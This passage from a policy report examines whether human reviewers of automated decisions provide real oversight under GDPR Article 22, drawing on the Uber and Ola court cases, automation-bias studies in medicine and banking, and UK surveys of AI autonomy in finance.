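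Missing records made the tax office's position harder to defend. Under the 2018 guidelines, organisations should record how far people are involved, and at what stage, in their data protection impact assessment. The tax office had done one for fewer than 10% of the tools. In its published response, the tax office (Belastingdienst) lists the authority's concerns, including that meaningful intervention was sometimes absent or that the office had not yet been able to demonstrate it.

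If software picks someone's tax return for a light check, the selection itself normally doesn't need a human reviewer. Article 22 doesn't apply because the extra time and effort don't normally affect that person significantly. That can change if the tax office keeps the person's risk label and selects them again every year because of it.

### The Uber and Ola cases

The courts have examined a company's claims about its reviewers most closely in a case against Uber. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts because it suspected them of fraud, and the drivers asked a court in Amsterdam for, among other things, information about the logic of the decision. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), the discussion was mostly about whether the decision was "solely" automated. The answer could determine what Uber had to disclose, because it was unclear whether the right to such information went beyond decisions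 covered by Article 22 (Metikoš, 2023).

Uber told the court that software only detected possible fraud and that a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience. Uber said two team members had to agree before it closed an account. In March 2021 the district court accepted this explanation, found that there had been meaningful human intervention and rejected the claim, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

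The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. According to the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber again described a two-step process, in which software called ERAF first applied dozens of rules to detect fraud and two members of the risk team then took part in the decision. The drivers objected that they had had no chance to give their side or contest the decision.

This time Uber's description of the process was not enough. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after an initial warning and temporary block and based its final decision on that conversation. Uber had also not made clear the employees' qualifications and knowledge. The court rejected the "human in the loop" defence and found the reviews only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection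 rights*.

Both courts considered essentially the same procedure and differed mainly on how much Uber had to prove. Two specialists who must agree may be no more reliable than one employee clicking a button if both simply read the software's fraud report and sign it. In a fraud case, the driver may be the only one who knows that a closed road caused a suspicious detour, so a team that never asks will have trouble finding the software's mistakes. This does not mean that a reviewer must always speak to the person concerned.

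In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers the explanation it owed them. It ordered the company to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* by the drivers' union ADCU.

The case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, was about whether anybody took part in the decisions at all, rather than whether the people who took part did anything that mattered, as in the Uber case. Ola's software imposed penalties on drivers' pay, and in 2021 the district court found that this happened without human intervention. The drivers' lawyer said that, to his knowledge, no court had previously found workers to be subject to automated decisions under Article 22, according to UK Human Rights Blog (2021). The Court of Appeal decided the Ola case on the same day as the Uber case and again ruled largely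 for the drivers.

The Dutch draft cites an Austrian ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they don't adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

#### The 2026 fine

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine under the GDPR so far. The fine concerned temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The French authority, the CNIL, which worked on the case, reports a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

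Uber plans to appeal. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. But the authority treated even a temporary suspension as a significant decision, because a driver who can't work loses income immediately. A careful review a week later would not have changed that, which is a risk for companies that keep their reviewers for the final decision.

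A sign-off may not be practical for some of Uber's other decisions. WIE International has brought a collective claim alleging that Uber's software decides which driver is offered each ride and what the driver is paid, without human intervention. No one could review each decision in the time a passenger will wait for a ride. If the court finds that these decisions fall under Article 22, Uber will need one of the article's exceptions, and WIE International argues that none applies.

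### What evidence shows that a review is real?

An organisation that relies on its reviewers should be able to show what they can do and what they do in practice. The Dutch draft suggests several kinds of evidence, and the definitions in California, Colorado and the UK overlap with many of them.

| Evidence | What would support a real review | Why it isn't proof |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to overturn | Reviewers can change the result and know how to do so | They may never use this power |
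| Access to the file | They can see the documents behind the score and ask for more | They may not open them |
| Time per case | They have long enough to read what matters | They may spend the time on something else |
| Training | They know the software's limits and common errors | They may attend a course and learn little |
| Override rate | They change some of the results | They may change the wrong ones |
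| No penalty for disagreeing | Managers don't punish reasonable overrides | Managers may discourage them informally |

A person can have formal authority over a system but be unable to use it. In one of the Dutch draft's examples, monitoring software emails a manager an alert that an employee is underperforming. The manager immediately sees that the software has confused two employees, but nobody has explained how to correct the system.

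Fear of punishment can stop staff from overriding a system as effectively as the lack of an override button. When Polish job centres introduced software to profile unemployed people, the staff handbook included a warning that the system recorded every change. A trainer told staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely overrode the software, and a review of their formal powers alone would not have shown why.

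#### Sixty-three seconds

A bank employee who had to review 400 refusals in a seven-hour day would have 63 seconds for each case, with no time for breaks or phone calls. That is far more than the average of 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each claim. It may be enough to confirm that an applicant left out a required document, but it is hardly enough to read three months of bank statements and consider an explanation for a missed payment.

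The average can also hide large differences. The employee might spend ten seconds on each of 380 cases and almost 18 minutes on each of the other 20. This could be a sensible way to find difficult cases, but Article 22 protects each applicant separately, and the 380 applicants don't benefit from the care the employee took over the other 20 files. The Dutch authority sets no minimum time, which is reasonable because a simple decision needs less time than a complicated one.

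#### The override rate

The override rate, the share of results that reviewers change, is easy to measure but can easily be misleading. Suppose the software is wrong in 2% of the 400 refusals, or eight cases. A perfect reviewer would change those eight, for an override rate of 2%. A reviewer who reversed eight refusals at random would have the same rate but would probably correct none of the errors. A rate of zero looks suspicious over a year, but over one morning it may only mean that the software made no mistakes.

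A high override rate may mean that reviewers think for themselves, but it may also mean that the software is poor or that reviewers distrust it without good reason. The Dutch authority therefore treats the rate as a starting point for further investigation.

Planted errors are more informative because the organisation already knows the right answer. The authority suggests introducing misleading data or outputs and checking whether reviewers notice. If the bank plants 20 wrong refusals over a month and an employee approves 19 of them, the employee is probably not examining the files. The bank would have to catch these cases before any real applicant received a letter. It would also have to explain the tests carefully, because the authority warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question the software.

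None of these figures is enough by itself, but together they can be convincing. An employee who has 63 seconds per case, can't see bank statements, made no overrides in a year and missed 19 errors is almost certainly giving a nominal sign-off. An employee with the same override rate who has 15 minutes per case, writes notes on the evidence and finds most of the planted errors may just be working with accurate software.

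### Where other laws ask something else

Under the AI Act, the main issue is whether the assigned people can oversee the system effectively, regardless of whether they approve each case. Once the Act's duties apply, a bank that has someone approve every refusal could still breach Article 26 if that person lacks the training or authority for the role.

Someone who approves each refusal may also be badly placed to oversee the whole process. Baum and Laux point out that an overseer may need to correct the people in the process as well as the software. If loan officers have started approving everything, somebody should notice and reduce their workload or change their screens. A loan officer who is also the overseer would have to notice this about their own work. Baum and Laux think organisations should treat such double roles as a design problem.

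Rules that reserve a decision for a qualified person are closer to Article 22. For example, a doctor's signature doesn't satisfy California's SB 1120 if the doctor hasn't looked at the patient's case.

The question doesn't arise under a rule that only requires reasons, such as the American rule that lenders must explain credit denials. A denial letter must give specific and accurate reasons, whether or not an employee clicked "approve".

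### Do strict tests make oversight real?

The case for strict tests is that companies will otherwise do the minimum. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a policy group, told the Dutch authority that intervention must be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable". The Uber case supports this position. The company won in 2021 by describing its procedure and lost in 2023 when the court wanted evidence of what its staff had done. A company that expects judges to ask for such evidence has good reason to give reviewers more time and keep records of their work.

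The opposing view is that strict tests mainly make the paperwork look better. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare vague claims about a "human in the loop" to greenwashing. They quote the researcher Ben Green, who argued that oversight policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm. Article 22 gives companies a strong incentive to overstate human involvement, because its restrictions don't apply if they can show that a person was meaningfully involved.

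A bank could fake meaningful human oversight. If a regulator checked the time spent on each case, the bank could program each file to stay open for three minutes. If the regulator were suspicious of low override rates, managers could tell staff to reverse 3% of refusals. No regulator can see whether the employee was thinking about the applicant during those three minutes, which is also why automation bias is so difficult to prove.

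This is a good argument against relying on one number, but a weaker one against strict tests in general. A bank would find it much harder to fake its results on a month of planted errors that it didn't choose, or notes from conversations that applicants can confirm. It also matters who has the burden of proof, because if the bank must show that its review was real, applicants don't have to find out what happened inside the bank.

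Green's wider objection is harder to answer, because even a real review can make a bad system look respectable. The Dutch authority similarly warns in its draft that the many questions about human intervention can hide the fact that a decision is inherently unethical. For example, giving reviewers another ten minutes per case doesn't help if a bank shouldn't use a particular kind of data at all.

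#### Monitoring instead of approving

Shifting some effort from approving every case to monitoring might protect people better. Suppose the bank holds all 400 refusals until the end of the day, and the employee examines a random 40 of them. The employee then has ten and a half minutes per file instead of 63 seconds. If a broken data feed has caused 20 of the refusals, the sample has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. An employee who recognises the fault can stop the whole batch before any letters go out, which protects all 20 applicants.

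The power to stop the batch is essential, because an employee who could only correct the sampled files would help two of the 20 on average. The arrangement is also much worse at finding isolated mistakes. If the software has misread one applicant's income, there is a 90% chance that nobody looks at that file. Monitoring can also become nominal if the employee only glances at a dashboard.

Baum and Laux are therefore right that someone who can intervene may protect people better than someone who must approve every case, but this depends on the kind of error. A monitor is better at catching faults that affect many people, while a reviewer who reads each file is better at catching mistakes about unusual personal circumstances. The bank can't choose freely between the two, because Article 22 requires somebody to examine the other 360 refusals as well, unless an exception applies. At ten and a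 half minutes each, the bank would need nine more employees.

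## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Hiring nine more employees would help the bank's applicants only if the employees could tell a wrong refusal from a right one. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that people usually can't. The article covers 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on governments' use of algorithms. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some let officials depart from the software's advice, and others call for "meaningful" oversight. Policymakers rarely cited evidence that officials could oversee algorithms in these ways.

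Green compares these demands with research findings. Officials are expected to be able to override the software, but people tend to reject good advice and accept bad advice. Officials are expected to understand the software, but explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more. Officials are also expected to weigh all the relevant information, but automation bias persists despite training and even explicit instructions to check the output.

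Green uses a court case to illustrate the wider objection that human oversight can make flawed software look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, when sentencing them. The court relied on judges' discretion to guard against the software's errors. It upheld the sentence before it because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentences only by influencing them, so there is no reason to use one that may never change a sentence.

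Green draws on a wide range of studies but doesn't calculate how often reviewers fail, and in some of the studies they did well. Experiments with doctors show more clearly how much reviewers' performance depends on the task.

### Doctors and faulty advice

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2023) asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to examine 200 knee scans for a torn ligament. Each clinician read all the scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without. The researchers had told them how accurate the AI was, shown them examples of its mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely.

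With the AI, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and their errors fell from about 1,020 to 290 in 8,000 readings. In 132 of those 290 cases (45.5%), a clinician who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong answer. The researchers attribute these errors to automation bias. The percentage is high partly because few other errors remained.

The study's figures also allow a separate calculation for the scans that the AI got right and those it got wrong:

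| | Share of readings | Clinicians right without AI | Clinicians right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI was right | 91% | 88% | 99% |
| AI was wrong | 9% | 77% | 67% |
| All readings | 100% | 87% | 96% |

Wrong advice from the AI harmed the clinicians' judgment, but they still gave the right answer in two-thirds of the readings where the AI was wrong. They also rarely replaced a correct AI diagnosis with a wrong one, so their review reduced the AI's error rate of 9% to under 4%. Some of the apparent harm may be ordinary inconsistency, since people who read the same scan twice sometimes change their minds. In a few cases, clinicians who had been wrong on their own got the answer right despite wrong advice from the AI.

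The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all denied that the AI had misled them. Asking doctors is therefore not a reliable way for a hospital to find out whether they rely too much on software.

An experiment on mammograms had a much worse result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each one. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81% to 25% among the moderately experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

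Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. The radiologists had first seen the system make ten correct suggestions in a row, whereas the knee study's clinicians had seen examples of the AI's mistakes. This may explain part of the difference between the results. The experiment measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, but it can't be used to predict how many errors a real product would cause, because a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases would probably not stay in use for long.

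#### Language models

Newer trials test advice from language models, which can write a persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for one such trial in Pakistan in *Trust or Verify?*. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

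Physicians who received the original recommendations scored 84.9% for their reasoning, compared with 73.3% for physicians whose recommendations contained errors in half of their cases. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 8 to 20. If the second group did as well as the first on the cases without errors, it scored about 28 points lower on the cases with errors. The first group ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the second group did so in 76.1%.

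The physicians chose whether to look at the advice, so they weren't following an employer's instructions to use it. The trial had no group of untrained physicians for comparison, so it can't show whether the training helped. But the physicians were still vulnerable to faulty advice after 20 hours of training, which is more than many employers will give the people who oversee their software.

### Recruiters and bank staff

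Bank employees who review software's output need to notice unfairness as well as mistakes. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran a large experiment to test whether they do. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment.

The researchers first asked 528 people in Germany and Italy to add up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes. They also had them play a game in which they received a loan, invested it at a profit and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results as measures of job performance and creditworthiness, and trained two kinds of AI to predict them. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" AI did not use either characteristic.

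Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. Some decided alone, some with advice from the fair AI and some with advice from the generic AI. The researchers told those advised by the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They paid all the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

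The professionals followed the two AIs equally often. Those who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. EU Policy Lab (2025), the centre's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

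The professionals often overrode the AI. Even when it rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore see a reluctance to follow algorithms rather than automation bias. This result is awkward for a regulator because reviewers who overrode the software very often still let it turn a preference for women into discrimination against them.

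The experiment may underestimate reviewers, because most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the AI, even the discriminatory one. But real employees may have similar incentives. The 13 participants who were interviewed tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

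### Police, judges and job centres

Field studies are harder to interpret than experiments because researchers often don't know what the right decision would have been. In the field studies Green cites, some reviewers trusted the software too much, while others overrode it and introduced their own bias. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often reject software's advice to release a defendant before trial, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

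Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use software to help decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. An evaluation found that they overrode many of the software's errors, which is good evidence that oversight can work in practice.

Poland's job centres profiled unemployed people from 2014 to 2019. An official interviewed each person and recorded their answers by choosing from fixed lists. The software gave each answer between 0 and 8 points and assigned the person to one of three groups based on the total. According to HIIG, 2% of people were in the first group, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, whose members could apply for only a few kinds of help.

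AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in an official evaluation, 44% of the job centres described the profiling as useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Yet GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) found that many staff treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while others used the profile as one part of a wider assessment. The rules made it difficult to change someone's group, and the warnings from trainers probably discouraged staff from trying.

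Some staff adjusted profiles to match what the unemployed person wanted. Since staff picked the answers, they could presumably do this during the interview, without formally overriding the result. An official override rate would not include such changes.

Psychologists usually attribute oversight failures to the limits of human attention. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) found that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology also shaped what staff did in the Polish system. These factors fit the evidence from the job centres better than automation bias does, because many staff had noticed the software's faults and still left its results unchanged.

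### When do people and software do better together?

The largest comparison so far, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how much results vary), a medium to large effect. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. A hospital that wants to improve its doctors' diagnoses therefore has good reason to give them AI. If the AI is already more accurate than the doctors, though, having them make the final decision may produce less accurate diagnoses than the AI would alone.

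Combining people and AI helped most when people alone were more accurate than the AI. In one study, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the same researchers tested the detection of fake hotel reviews, people alone reached 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people can tell when to trust the AI only if they are good at the task themselves.

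This average covers very different experiments, and there are exceptions. In the knee study, the AI was right in 91% of readings and the clinicians in 87%, but together they reached 96%. Clinicians without specialist training rose from 79% alone to 95.5% with the AI. In the pooled results, combining people and AI lowered performance when they had to choose from a fixed set of options, as a loan officer does. When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, performance improved on average, but the gain was too small to rule out chance.

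The experiments all predate today's models. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a later trial, found that access to a language model didn't significantly improve physicians' reasoning, and that the model alone scored higher than the physicians who could use it. If the earlier pattern still holds, human review will reduce accuracy in more tasks as models improve, and reviewers would then need to be very selective about what they change.

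### When does review remove more errors than it adds?

Suppose software makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. Reviewers check all 1,000, correcting 30% of the wrong decisions, which is 15, and wrongly overturning 2% of the 950 correct ones, which is 19. That leaves 50 − 15 + 19 = 54 errors, four more than without review.

A 2% error rate, which most people would consider careful, leads to many wrong overrides here because there are 19 times as many correct decisions as wrong ones. If the decisions are all yes or no, review reduces errors only when more than half of the overrides are right. Of these reviewers' 34 overrides, 15 were right.

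| | Errors before review | Corrected | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 15 | 19 | 54 |
| Reviewers correct half of the errors | 50 | 25 | 19 | 44 |
| Reviewers overturn only 1% of correct decisions | 50 | 15 | 10 | 45 |
| Reviewers see only 200 doubtful decisions, including 40 of the errors | 50 | 12 | 3 | 41 |
| The software is worse | 100 | 30 | 18 | 88 |
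| The software is better | 10 | 3 | 20 | 27 |

To break even at the starting point, reviewers would have to correct 38% of the errors or wrongly overturn fewer than 1.6% of the correct decisions. With much better software, the same reviewers would nearly triple the number of errors. An organisation therefore can't assume a review process that worked with its old system will work with a new one.

Sending reviewers only the doubtful cases gives the best result for the original software, even though the reviewers are no better than before. It also gives them five times as long for each case. But it works only if someone can identify the doubtful cases. If the 200 cases were a random sample, they would include about ten errors, and the reviewers would correct three and introduce four new ones.

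The clinicians in the knee study clearly improved on the AI because they corrected 67% of its errors and changed less than 1% of its correct answers to wrong ones. At the same rates, about 23 of these 1,000 decisions would still have been wrong after review.

The calculation counts all errors equally, but a bank or court might not. If wrongly refusing someone did twice as much harm as wrongly approving them, and all 15 corrections reversed wrongful refusals while all 19 new errors were wrongful approvals, the review would be worthwhile even though it added more errors than it corrected. American judges who jail people the software would have released do the opposite, risking more wrongful detentions to avoid wrongful releases.

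### What improves review?

*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, a review of reviews, found that the reviews it covered mostly recommend remedies without assessing how well they work. Individual experiments have tested a few of these remedies.

#### Explanations and warnings

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that software show a confidence level for each result and give a clear rationale, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels made a significant difference on average. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. When the AI also explained its predictions, accuracy still fell by about nine points.

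*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more specific warning, with better results. In this trial, 72 physicians with AI training each received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been in earlier tests, and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The colour reflected the average accuracy rating from three other language models. Physicians who saw these warnings scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9.

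This is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested in a randomised trial with a recent model. But the researchers planted the errors, and other models may detect a planted error more easily than one they would have made themselves. If all four models misread the same unusual case, the light will be green when the physician most needs a warning. Physicians may also come to rely on the light instead of their own judgment.

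#### Hiding doubtful advice

Another option is to show the software's advice only when it is likely to help. Wang and colleagues identified the range of results in which the AI misled clinicians more often than it corrected them, and estimated that hiding its diagnosis in that range would have reduced automation bias by 41.7%. They simulated this using the clinicians' earlier answers, so nobody knows how the clinicians would have reacted to seeing no diagnosis.

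Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated a similar approach with records from hospitals in Nashville and Boston. One model predicted which emergency patients would need intensive care, die or return within 30 days. A second model, the auditor, hid the first model's predictions when they were likely to be wrong or very uncertain. When the first model was more accurate than the clinicians, this arrangement did better than the clinicians alone and was at least as fair to different groups of patients. When the clinicians were more accurate, the clinicians alone were at least as fair as the arrangement.

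The result depends on how the simulated clinicians behaved. They accepted every warning about certain vulnerable patients and one in five warnings about other patients, but never accepted a prediction that someone was less ill than they had thought. Real clinicians might treat a missing prediction as a sign of danger, or as a sign that nothing was wrong.

#### Deciding before seeing the answer

The Dutch authority suggests that reviewers decide before they see the software's answer. The knee study allows a rough estimate of what this could achieve, because the clinicians also read every scan without the AI. In 17.7% of readings, either the clinician or the AI was wrong, but not both. In 2.1%, both were wrong.

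Suppose a hospital compared each clinician's independent answer with the AI's and sent every disagreement to a second doctor. If that doctor always chose correctly, at most 2.1% of diagnoses would be wrong, compared with 3.6% when clinicians could see the AI's answer from the start. But the second doctor would have to review almost a fifth of the scans, and be right in about 92% of the disagreements to match the 3.6% error rate. Independent judgment therefore makes most sense where errors can do serious harm and a reliable second opinion is available.

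#### Workload and planted errors

Reviewers may do a worse job when they have to check everything. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 exam answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check each one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline marks. The workshops examined how people experience the task, so they don't show which approach finds the most errors. In recruitment, *Check the box!* found that how thoroughly people checked an AI's preselection of applicants affected the quality of their decisions.

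No published trials seem to establish how many decisions about people one reviewer can handle, or whether planting errors among those decisions makes reviewers more careful. An organisation can still use planted errors to measure how many errors reviewers catch, but it has to plant correct decisions too. Otherwise, a reviewer who reverses every refusal would catch all the planted errors, and the organisation would not see that the reviewer was also reversing correct refusals.

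A bank also needs more test cases than it might expect. If an employee catches six of 20 planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere between 12% and 54%, so the bank can't tell whether it is above the 38% needed in the example. Employees rarely overturn correct decisions, so measuring how often they do takes hundreds of cases. The bank will usually have to combine the results of several employees, which lets it judge whether its review process works but not whether any one person is good at it.

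### What accuracy doesn't measure

One reply to this evidence is that human review has purposes besides catching errors, such as dignity, accountability and a chance to be heard. *Better together* treats human oversight as a means to fairness and notes that the CJEU has linked the two, including in the SCHUFA case. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) examines whether the choice of decision-makers affects how fair people think a decision is. However, an organisation could make an unfair process feel fair by having a friendly employee explain it.

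The experiments also leave out much of what a reviewer can do in an appeal. In the Joint Research Centre's study, the professionals saw the same facts about each applicant as the AI and couldn't ask for more. Ana's reviewer can look at her new card statement, and Ben's can read the repair log. An employee who is no better than the software at judging the same data may still correct its mistakes with new information. These poor results are therefore a stronger argument against having someone approve every decision on a screen than against a proper appeal.

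Koulu's *Proceduralizing control and discretion* warns that oversight can become an "empty procedural shell" that justifies the use of algorithms without protecting anyone's rights. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that profiling in Poland deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal. An official took part in every interview, but the government stopped using the system because of a case that the Human Rights Commissioner brought in the Constitutional Court.

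Green also disputes that human oversight makes anyone properly accountable. When something goes wrong, an agency can blame the official who approved the decision, although its leaders chose the software and set the working conditions. Green would hold the leaders accountable before the agency uses an algorithm, by requiring it to explain in writing why it should use one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get approval after a public review. Walter (2023) similarly recommends using human overseers only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand.

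Such a rule would have stopped many of the arrangements in these studies, or at least forced someone to test them first. But an organisation can't fully test its reviewers before they have real cases, and laboratory results may not carry over. A short trial in which the software's decisions don't yet take effect would partly solve this. Green's proposal is designed for governments, which answer to the public. For a private bank, a financial supervisor would have to ask for the evidence instead.

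## Do the mandates hold back automation in finance and health?

A mandate for human oversight holds back automation only if an organisation would otherwise have let software decide alone. If a bank would have kept its loan officers anyway, the law may give it more paperwork, but it doesn't reduce automation. Financial firms seem to keep people involved in many decisions where no law requires it. In health, some rules do block software that hospitals could use now, most clearly for reading X-rays and mammograms.

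### Forbidding autonomy or making it expensive

Some rules forbid an organisation to remove the person, others make doing so more expensive, and others leave the choice to the organisation.

| Effect on removing the person | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids it | GDPR ban on solely automated decisions, unless an exception applies | UK radiation rules on X-ray reports; US rules that reserve refusals of care for clinicians |
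| Makes it more expensive | AI Act duties for credit scoring; limits on trading algorithms | Evidence that regulators require for an autonomous device; AI Act duties for medical devices |
| Leaves the choice open | US rules on credit refusals | US rules on approvals of care by insurers |

Suppose a bank employee spends five minutes reviewing each loan application that the bank's software refuses, and each review costs the bank €4. In 1,000 refusals the employee finds ten mistakes, and each correction earns the bank €300 in profit. The reviews cost €4,000 and bring in €3,000, so the bank would stop them if the law allowed. If each correction earned €1,000, the bank would keep the reviews without any law, so the mandate would not change what it does.

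### How much do financial firms leave to software?

Some of the most detailed figures come from the UK, where the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority regularly survey financial firms about AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers 118 firms, which reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making. In about a quarter of those, the software made a range of decisions by itself but was designed to involve people in critical or ambiguous ones. Only 2% of all uses were fully autonomous.

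The regulators published their next survey on 26 October 2026. It had 196 respondents, of which 105 answered detailed questions about AI agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports how much freedom they give these agents:

| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within set rules | 46% |
| Act on their own, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
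| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

A firm can appear in several rows, and the last row represents about two firms. The two figures of 2% are not comparable, so they don't show whether anything changed between the surveys. The 2024 figure is a share of all uses of AI, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms and covers only agents. A bank with 300 AI systems counts fully in the 2026 figure even if only one of them is a broadly autonomous agent.

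CIO Dive reports on another survey, from the non-profit Cloud Security Alliance, in which 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and 93% of those gave them autonomy. That is about 58% of all the firms, compared with 2% in the British survey. Much of the gap probably comes from how the surveys define autonomy. An agent that can act within set rules has some autonomy, and 46% of the British firms had such agents.

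DIGIT reports that 34% of the British firms used or planned to use agents for automated customer communications, but no more than 9% expected to use them within the coming year to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes firms as reluctant to let agents make such high-impact decisions. British law doesn't require an employee to approve each trade or payment, so firms must have other reasons for this reluctance.

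#### What firms say about the law

In 2024 firms named data protection and privacy as the largest regulatory constraint on their use of AI. This category covers rules on collecting, sharing and securing data as well as limits on automated decisions, so the answer doesn't show that firms wanted to remove people from decisions. The largest non-regulatory constraint was the safety, security and robustness of the models. The Bank of England's summary ranks regulatory and non-regulatory constraints separately, so it doesn't show which held firms back more.

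When regulators asked firms directly, few blamed the rules. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that the industry did not see current frameworks as an obstacle to safe adoption, though it wanted more practical guidance. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that banks and insurers supported its approach at three meetings in late 2025. But these participants were talking to their own supervisor, so they had a reason to soften any criticism.

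The participants also described a less direct effect. Their firms' risk departments were cautious about AI, partly because of a shortage of expertise and partly to show supervisors that the firm complied with their expectations. This caution could delay the use of AI. A firm may therefore keep a person in a process, even if no rule requires it, because a signature is easy to show to a supervisor. A survey that asked only about legal bans would miss this effect.

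International firms said that differences between British, American and EU rules raised their compliance costs, slowed adoption and kept them from using the same AI system across borders. This supports the view that regulation delays automation, but their complaint was about AI rules as a whole, and human oversight is only one part of them.

Interviews outside finance suggest that many companies are introducing AI too quickly. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, many of them at technology companies. Five were confused about how the AI Act would affect them, but 13 described a rush to introduce AI without properly considering the risks. The researchers found the participants through their own networks, so these numbers can't represent a whole industry.

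### Trading algorithms and fraud checks

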